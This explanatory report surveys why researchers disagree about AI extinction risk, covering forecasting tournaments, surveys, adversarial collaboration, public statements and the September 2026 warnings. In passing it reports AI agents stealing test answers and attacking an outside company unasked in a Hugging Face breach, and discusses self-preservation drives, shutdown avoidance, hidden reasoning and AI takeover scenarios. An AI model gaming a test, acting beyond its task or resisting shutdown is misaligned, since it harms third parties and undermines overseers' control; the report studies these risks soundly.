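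These results don't show that worried people forecast better, because the group was forecasting only about a year ahead, while the tournament's participants had been forecasting almost three years ahead. Within the group, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

LEAP is too new to have much of a track record, but one of its forecasts already looks low. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

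### Whether accuracy shows whom to trust on extinction

So far, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions is almost no help in choosing between high and low estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' scores on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations that were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

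One likely reason is that the questions require different kinds of judgment. Someone forecasting a benchmark score has to judge how fast AI will improve. Someone forecasting extinction also has to judge matters that the olympiad result doesn't bear on, such as whether advanced AI would turn against people and whether people could stop it. Some tournament teams also discussed whether an AI would make the effort to hunt down the millions of people who live in very remote places.

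It does undermine one reason for low estimates, the belief that very capable AI is a long way off. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much this belief mattered. The superforecasters who answered it had a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, which rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. The superforecasters' estimate was then still only about a sixth of the experts', so most of the gap must come from something other than expected dates.

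AI systems may soon have better forecasting records than any person. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they already equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the median forecast of four leading models. The median chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, while LEAP's experts forecast 5% by 2100. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

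The models' forecasting record has the same limitation as the human one. Alexander leaves open how far their skill carries over to less traditional kinds of forecast. The models have also presumably learned from a great deal of human writing about AI risk, including earlier forecasts, so their estimates are not independent of the experts'.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will further test each group's understanding of the pace of AI progress, but not of its dangers.

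## Studies of why researchers disagree

Surveys and tournaments show how widely people's estimates of the danger differ, but reveal much less about why. To study the reasons directly, some researchers have asked AI experts what they know about safety research, interviewed them at length, and had people on opposite sides work through their differences together. The simplest explanation to test is that sceptics haven't come across the arguments for concern.

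### Familiarity with safety research

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field argues for this explanation using a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Around two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study.

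Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews by another researcher. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | All who agreed (%) | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
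|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

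Field's summary gives 78% for the last statement. People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls these beliefs the "AI as controllable tool" view. The last two statements belong to an opposing "AI as uncontrollable agent" view. People with the "controllable tool" view also tended to want AGI sooner.

These are clusters of beliefs, and they don't divide the respondents into two camps. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The groups also differed little on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but much more on whether people could simply switch off a badly behaved AI. The averages for safety researchers are fragile, though. All are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people gave these answers.

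Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research, including *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Suppose one AI's goal is to cure a disease and another's is to win at chess. Neither can succeed if someone switches it off, and both can do more with extra computing power. Each therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, although nobody gave it either aim. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument relies on this idea.

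Only 21% of respondents knew the idea "well" or "a fair amount", though Field's summary wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so about 37% knew at least a little. That is still less than the 51% who expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so some respondents accepted a central part of the idea without knowing the term.

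Field found that people who knew these ideas were more worried, and concluded that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than people) thought we could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so this knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

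The correlation would look the same if worry led people to seek out safety research. Occupation could also produce it, since safety researchers learn terms like "instrumental convergence" at work. Only about 23 respondents knew that term well or fairly well, and safety researchers could make up a third of them.

Field's survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because just 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading is very different from knowing a subject.

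A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared each person's answers before and after the event for 89 people. Among those who had previously heard a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. 39% of people with moderate knowledge raised their estimate, as did 22% of those who had read or heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

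So hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least briefly. But the study had no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Those who already knew the arguments well did not arrive with higher estimates than newcomers, which counts against Field's explanation. However, everyone had chosen to attend, and well-read sceptics had little reason to, so familiarity with the arguments could be linked to higher estimates among researchers generally but not in this audience.

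### When sceptics studied the arguments for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding test in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, its 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute chose eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31.

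They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which billions of people live comfortably but have lost control to AI would not count.

| Group | Median at the start (%) | Median at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10 | 0.12 |
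| Concerned participants | 25 | 20 |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The institute's 2022 tournament had ended in a similar stalemate.

By the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity can't be the main reason these sceptics gave low estimates. The sceptics may still have had gaps in their understanding. A reader who compared the summaries pointed out that the sceptics' version omitted the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The project shows that informed people can remain sceptical, but most of its sceptics were not AI researchers,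 so it doesn't show how many sceptical researchers are familiar with the arguments.

Scholars in other fields often change their minds slightly when they work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in such projects said they had updated their beliefs somewhat, 24% said they had not, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

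### The search for questions that would change minds

The institute asked participants to look for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Based on the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

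Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because two people can expect a test to bring their estimates closer only if they disagree about how it will turn out. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, a worried expert puts it at 25%, and both see a 20% chance that a test will have an alarming result. That result would raise their estimates to 3.4% and 45%, and a reassuring one would lower them to 0.4% and 20%. The gap would be 41.6 points after an alarming result and 19.6 after a reassuring one. Weighted by how likely each result is, it averages 24 points, the same as before the test. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had often agreed about short-term developments in AI, so tests whose results they would predict differently are hard to find.

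The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group would learn much from AI's near-term economic effects. The sceptics made their forecasts three years before the summer 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted against outside organisations, so their 0.12% doesn't reflect the kind of evidence they considered most informative.

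McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* to find better questions, and came up with 75 whose answers would significantly change participants' views. Some of the most useful evidence may still come from other people's opinions. In the adversarial collaboration, each group said it would learn a lot from seeing whether its own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Participants may trust their peers to notice important evidence, but this also means their opinions aren't independent.

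The groups were closer about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

The sceptics put the chance that AI would have severe negative effects within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups disagree less about longer periods and a wider range of bad outcomes. But they changed the period and the outcomes together. The thousand-year question also counted a halving of the population and very low human well-being, so the answers don't show that the sceptics expect extinction to arrive later. Many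 sceptics found their own low estimates worrying, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Researchers in companies and universities

Most of these sceptics were forecasters by background. To learn how AI researchers differ among themselves, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were in academia, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

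Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many worried that it would bring on every other danger faster, and 17 raised the fear that people and institutions would not keep up. The share who named it is probably much higher than it would be among AI researchers generally, because the team found many of the 182 people it invited through papers and workshops on related subjects or through personal recommendations.

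Academics were more doubtful than company researchers that recursive self-improvement would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps getting faster without human help. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's difficulty coming up with ideas that change the direction of a field. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself recursively.

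The participants offered several explanations. Company researchers said that they had watched earlier objections fail as their models improved, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject, whereas a doctoral student said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics remember decades in which AI failed to live up to predictions, and peer review rewards them for finding fault. On the other hand, people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join frontier companies, and those companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors. The interviews can't show how much each explanation matters, partly because no second person checked how Field grouped the recurring themes.

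Secrecy could make the divide harder to close. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and only four expected a public release. If the first group is right, academics will have limited access to the evidence most likely to change their minds. This may be one reason almost all participants favoured more transparency. They were split on "red lines", which are limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed.

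### How the choice of people affects the result

In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median answer in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

| Group | How people came to be in it | Median (%) |
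|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, at the start | Chosen for their low estimates | 0.1 |
| Expert Survey, 2023 | Had published at a leading AI venue | 5 |
| Concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, at the start | Chosen for their high estimates | 25 |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Were attending a summit on existential risk | 25 |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | Chose to hear a talk about AI killing everyone | 40–60 |

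The questions differed; the Harvard question, for instance, assumed that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. But selection alone could produce much of the difference in results. If Grace's team had counted only the 47% of respondents who gave at least 10% on the main extinction question, the median would have been at least 19% instead of 5%.

The safety leaders probably chose the field because the danger worried them, so their agreement is weak evidence of how large the danger is, though this doesn't show that they are wrong.

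The leaders' estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak, at 0.25. Some of the spread came from the wording. One respondent would not have counted a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind remained. Most respondents wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, but they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over.

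### Different pictures of the same future

People who share a worry can still imagine very different things. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a workshop held in October 2026 by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. His group had to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. Everyone in the group was sceptical that going ahead would make sense, and one person refused to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list.

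The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that had little in common. Some wanted stronger defences against hacking, some wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI, and one condition was that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions differed because "we fundamentally did not have the same scenarios in mind". Some participants may have pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, still mostly confined to computers. Others may have pictured AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow, or AI that understands the world so differently that people couldn't tell what it was doing. Better cybersecurity would help a lot in the first scenario and hardly at all in the last.

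Conitzer noticed less of a split between academics and safety advocates than he remembered from a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California. Academics at that meeting mostly avoided the speculation that futurists enjoyed, because earlier overpromising had damaged the reputation of AI research. He finds people harder to sort into these groups today. Academics are still a little more cautious, but AI can already do so much that "not much speculation is needed".

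Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such differences in public arguments. In a September 2026 revision, they used several language models to split Lex Fridman podcast guests' statements about AI into individual premises. They then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never debated each other, and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the others were resolved. The table gives the results for existential risk.

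| Type of premise | Share of all premises (%) | Share of root disagreements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| Forecast: what will happen | 10.7 | 25.7 |
| Factual: what is true now | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 16.6 | 11.1 |

Most of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

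Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of researchers, and they may not state their values. The models were meant to fill in unstated premises, but they could have missed some. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues gave the two sides weeks to bring up differences in values, and also found that the sides differed mainly in what they expected to happen.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

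Koçak and colleagues expect disagreements about forecasts to change as evidence accumulates, and expect that research and well-chosen tests can narrow disagreements about causes. In the debate over AI risk, evidence can most easily narrow disagreements about timelines. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and each year of progress tests that belief. In the 2025 interviews, researchers said that milestones such as AI writing large amounts of correct code or carrying out research on its own would change their minds. A year later, Conitzer wrote that it was very hard to find tasks that AI researchers would confidently say AI could not do in the near future. But agreement on dates would leave most of the dispute unresolved, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI by 2100 about as confidently as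 the concerned group did.

Evidence can settle only part of the disagreement about how AI will behave. Tests can show whether current models resist shutdown or seek power, and the sceptics said that such demonstrations would shift their views. But for the reasons given earlier, tests of weaker systems can't establish how a superintelligence would behave.

Researchers also differ on whether society would respond in time. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) describes a common sceptical argument based on "checkpoints for intervention", the expectation that people will have chances to step in before a catastrophe. Each serious incident provides some evidence about whether they would, because it shows how quickly companies and governments act. But a good response to a small incident doesn't guarantee a good response to a much faster crisis. Warnings can also lead governments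 to act. If no catastrophe follows, sceptics may conclude that the warnings were wrong, while those who gave them may conclude that they worked.

Disagreement over standards of evidence is harder to settle, because the two sides would interpret the same results differently. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. One reader of the project's summary suggested that this difference may come from the subject, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, while a sceptic can point to the record. Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, and the results may show which approach works better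 over a few years, but short-term accuracy has so far been little guide to extinction risk.

New evidence about AI can't remove conflicts of interest. Company researchers gain when investors expect rapid progress, academics may protect their reputations by doubting it, and safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously. Studies of researchers who change jobs could help show how much these interests affect their views. In the interviews, the four former company researchers were more divided about the path to automated AI research than those still at the companies. That could mean that employment shapes opinion, that people with doubts are more likely to leave, or that those who left no longer see the newest models, but four people are too few to tell which. Even a clear answer would explain only why researchers hold their views, and their arguments would still need to be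 judged on the evidence.

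## Warnings, signed statements and researchers' views on the pace of development

Since 2023, many AI researchers have signed public statements about the danger of AI, and in September 2026 several employees of frontier AI companies publicly gave their own estimates of it. These statements and estimates show what particular people are willing to put their names to, but not how common their views are, because the warnings come only from people who chose to speak up.

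### How the demands changed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies kept training. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, though it didn't commit them to any specific action.

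The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and once there was also "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must be met, so the ban would stay in place if the public still objected, even if every scientist were convinced.

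In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the speed of automated AI research across all the leading companies. It does not ask any company to slow down now.

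| Statement | Published | Demand | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months | More than 30,000 by September 2023 |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | More than 350 at publication |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | 71,390 by July 2026 |
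| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Build the tools for a slowdown | More than 1,200 by July 29, 2026 |

The demands have not become steadily stronger or weaker over time. The two texts that would have stopped some work came from a campaigning nonprofit, while company leaders signed the two that left them free to continue. *Pacing the Frontier* still makes a more specific request than the extinction statement, because it identifies automated research as the problem and says what is missing.

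### What a signature means

The 71,390 signatures on the superintelligence statement include 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The total is more than three times the number of authors that Grace's team found at six leading AI venues, so most signatories are presumably members of the public. Some of the field's most eminent scientists, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, support the statement, but the number of signatures does not show how close scientists are to a consensus.

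Those who signed also want different things. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Bengio on what researchers must work out to advance safely towards superintelligence. In the same document, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says experts "want to ban it". Some signatories therefore seem to want a delay, and others something closer to a permanent ban. They can share a statement while nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, but they might well split if somebody found a way.

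The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* hold a similar range of views. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and Jan Leike. These three differ over how well alignment is going. About one in fifteen of the early signatories added a personal comment. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of a "possible need" for ways to coordinate, and hoped that companies would start designing them without waiting for the government. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". Gao's comment suggests that some of them want at least a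 slowdown.

The list had 1,171 names soon after publication on July 28 and passed 1,200 the next day. Estimating what share of employees agree would require knowing how many saw the statement and decided against signing. Some of those who didn't sign may have thought the danger exaggerated, others may have found the request too weak, and others may never sign anything. Senior executives' signatures can make the list weaker evidence of what employees think, because an employee whose chief executive has signed risks little by doing the same and may feel some pressure to. The executives' signatures matter mainly because they could direct their companies to take part in a coordinated slowdown.

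The timing probably helped too. Nolan notes that the statement followed OpenAI's disclosure of a breach at Hugging Face in which its models stole the answers to a test they were taking. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many people signed out of "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

A commitment that carried personal risk would reveal more about researchers' views than a signed statement. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to stop advancing AI if certain conditions are met, at some risk to themselves. The pledge could, for example, take effect only once enough others had joined, so that nobody gave up a job for nothing. The number of signatories would show how many researchers were ready to act on their concern. The proposal still needed a version that researchers might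 accept.

### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of text. In a post on X, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's AI reporter complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

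The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it operates under, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible developer, according to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*.

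Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade, but Common Dreams reported that he also said "the risk from present models is low". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone.

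Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's claim about what people inside the companies believe, but it doesn't confirm his date. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, about four years away, and gave no probability. Hubinger's estimate covers a period more than twice as long. Neither could establish how widely their colleagues share the fear, since a handful of employees could agree in public whether a large majority were worried or only a minority.

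Two days after the resignation, Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei and others in 2016. His warning is about a nearer time than Hubinger's and a different outcome, since people could permanently lose control of AI and still be alive. *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), published the day after the resignation, described the summer's security incidents as "a real-world preview" of losing control.

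Coxon's departure is better evidence of sincerity than a signature would be, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing more to gain from raising the company's valuation. That makes it hard to dismiss his post as marketing. He could still be wrong, since his work on pretraining gave him direct knowledge of how fast models were improving and how the companies behaved, but no special knowledge of how likely the models were to kill anyone.

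Employees who stay have interests on both sides. A warning that AI could overpower humanity also suggests that the company's product is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. But a real slowdown could reduce the value of employees' shares, and urging caution may hurt their careers. Researchers who recorded video statements for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, said that companies celebrate those who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters also reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" before selling shares to the public. Such a warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose any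 serious risk they can think of.

### Comparing the individual estimates

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in one of Palisade's videos that he saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said in his video that it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone.

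The highest of the new estimates came from Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who had also worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay TIME published on October 3, Irving (2026) wrote, "I believe there's about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI.

| Person | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
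|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | Unspecified | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | Unspecified | About 50% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Unspecified | 99% |
| Yann LeCun | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Unspecified | Effectively zero |

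Hubinger's and Nanda's estimates look similar but may differ greatly. If the risk were 10% in every decade, it would be about 65% over a century, since the chance of surviving all ten decades would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. But Hubinger may think that the next decade contains most of the danger, in which case his estimate for the whole century would be only slightly higher than his estimate for the decade.

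A figure of 10% is not unusual among AI researchers. On the Expert Survey's main extinction question in 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least that much, although the question had no time limit and included outcomes less severe than extinction. Senior people at the companies had also given such numbers before. Amodei, for instance, put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% in September 2025. A year later, millions of people noticed for the first time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" among people who hadn't known that researchers discussed the odds of extinction.

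Irving wants his 50% estimate to draw attention to basic debates about AI safety that he thinks will stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). He does not claim that the figure is precise. He argues that an AI could kill everyone if it were good enough at hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and coordinating with other AI agents. Companies already train AI for similar skills, which makes the danger easier to picture. But for a catastrophe to happen, the AI would also need a reason to act, and people would have to fail to stop it. Much of the 50% therefore depends on judgments about motives and human responses that other researchers dispute.

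In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give different estimates of the risk if one expected careful regulation and the other expected a race.

### Researchers who reject the estimates

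Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the danger of extinction is close to nil. He argues that a desire to dominate comes from evolving as a social species rather than from intelligence, so a very intelligent machine wouldn't have it unless somebody built it in. He also expects engineers to design AI around explicit objectives and guardrails, and to make it gradually safer as they improve it, as they did with aircraft.

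Researchers also disagree about how far away such machines are. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he warned that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that researchers should first have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared the warning to calling for urgent work on jet airliner safety in 1925.

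LeCun's argument about timing looks much weaker than it did in 2024, now that OpenAI has its automated research intern. He can still reply that language models are skilled with text and code but lack a cat's understanding of the physical world. But an AI could do a great deal of harm through computers alone.

LeCun's argument about motives does not depend on dates. Its opponents answer that instrumental convergence, explained earlier, could make an AI dangerous even if it had no desire to dominate. The Hugging Face breach partly supports them, since the agents were pursuing a good score on a test when they attacked a company nobody had asked them to attack. The breach also fits LeCun's view that badly designed objectives and missing guardrails are engineering faults people can fix. The main question is whether people can keep fixing such faults as the systems become more capable than they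 are. LeCun also has an interest in this debate, since he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company developing an alternative to language models.

Some other critics reject the numbers but don't claim the danger is near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of existential risk too unreliable for policy, and Dietterich refused to give one when Grace's team asked. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation says the value of its own survey results lies in showing how researchers perceive risks now, and "not in their predictive power". These objections apply to low estimates, such as LeCun's near-zero figure, as much as to high ones, such as Irving's 50%.

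Conitzer, who is concerned about recursive self-improvement, gives some support to this kind of doubt. He argues that researchers lack clear frameworks even for thinking about its likely outcomes. If he is right, a precise probability would suggest more understanding than anyone has, though a rough one might still show people that its author considers the danger serious.

The computer scientist Cal Newport reacted more angrily in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He noted that former employees had made similar claims before, and recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That prediction was wrong, which is a good reason to be wary of insiders' confidence about dates. Newport was more shocked that a senior Anthropic employee agreed with Coxon. Anyone who believes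 Hubinger's number can reasonably ask why Anthropic is still building the technology.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that he and Hassabis had both said at the World Economic Forum in January that they favoured slower development, but that both doubted an international agreement was feasible.

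Two developments had made Amodei more worried. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face breach, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is about capability and assumes that agents would still be as badly aligned as those in the breach, though developers are trying to prevent that.

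His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

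Training would continue throughout. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment. He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of that time could not yet scheme or act on their own in any coherent way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. That is a good argument about laboratory research, but defenders of the 2023 letter could answer that governments might have used the time to build the tools for a slowdown that *Pacing the Frontier* says the world still lacks.

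Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Some critics doubted whether Amodei should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that applied to every company could protect whichever one was ahead. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that it would not require developers to give up their commercial position. This is a reason to have somebody other than the companies set the rules, though it doesn't make his argument insincere or wrong.

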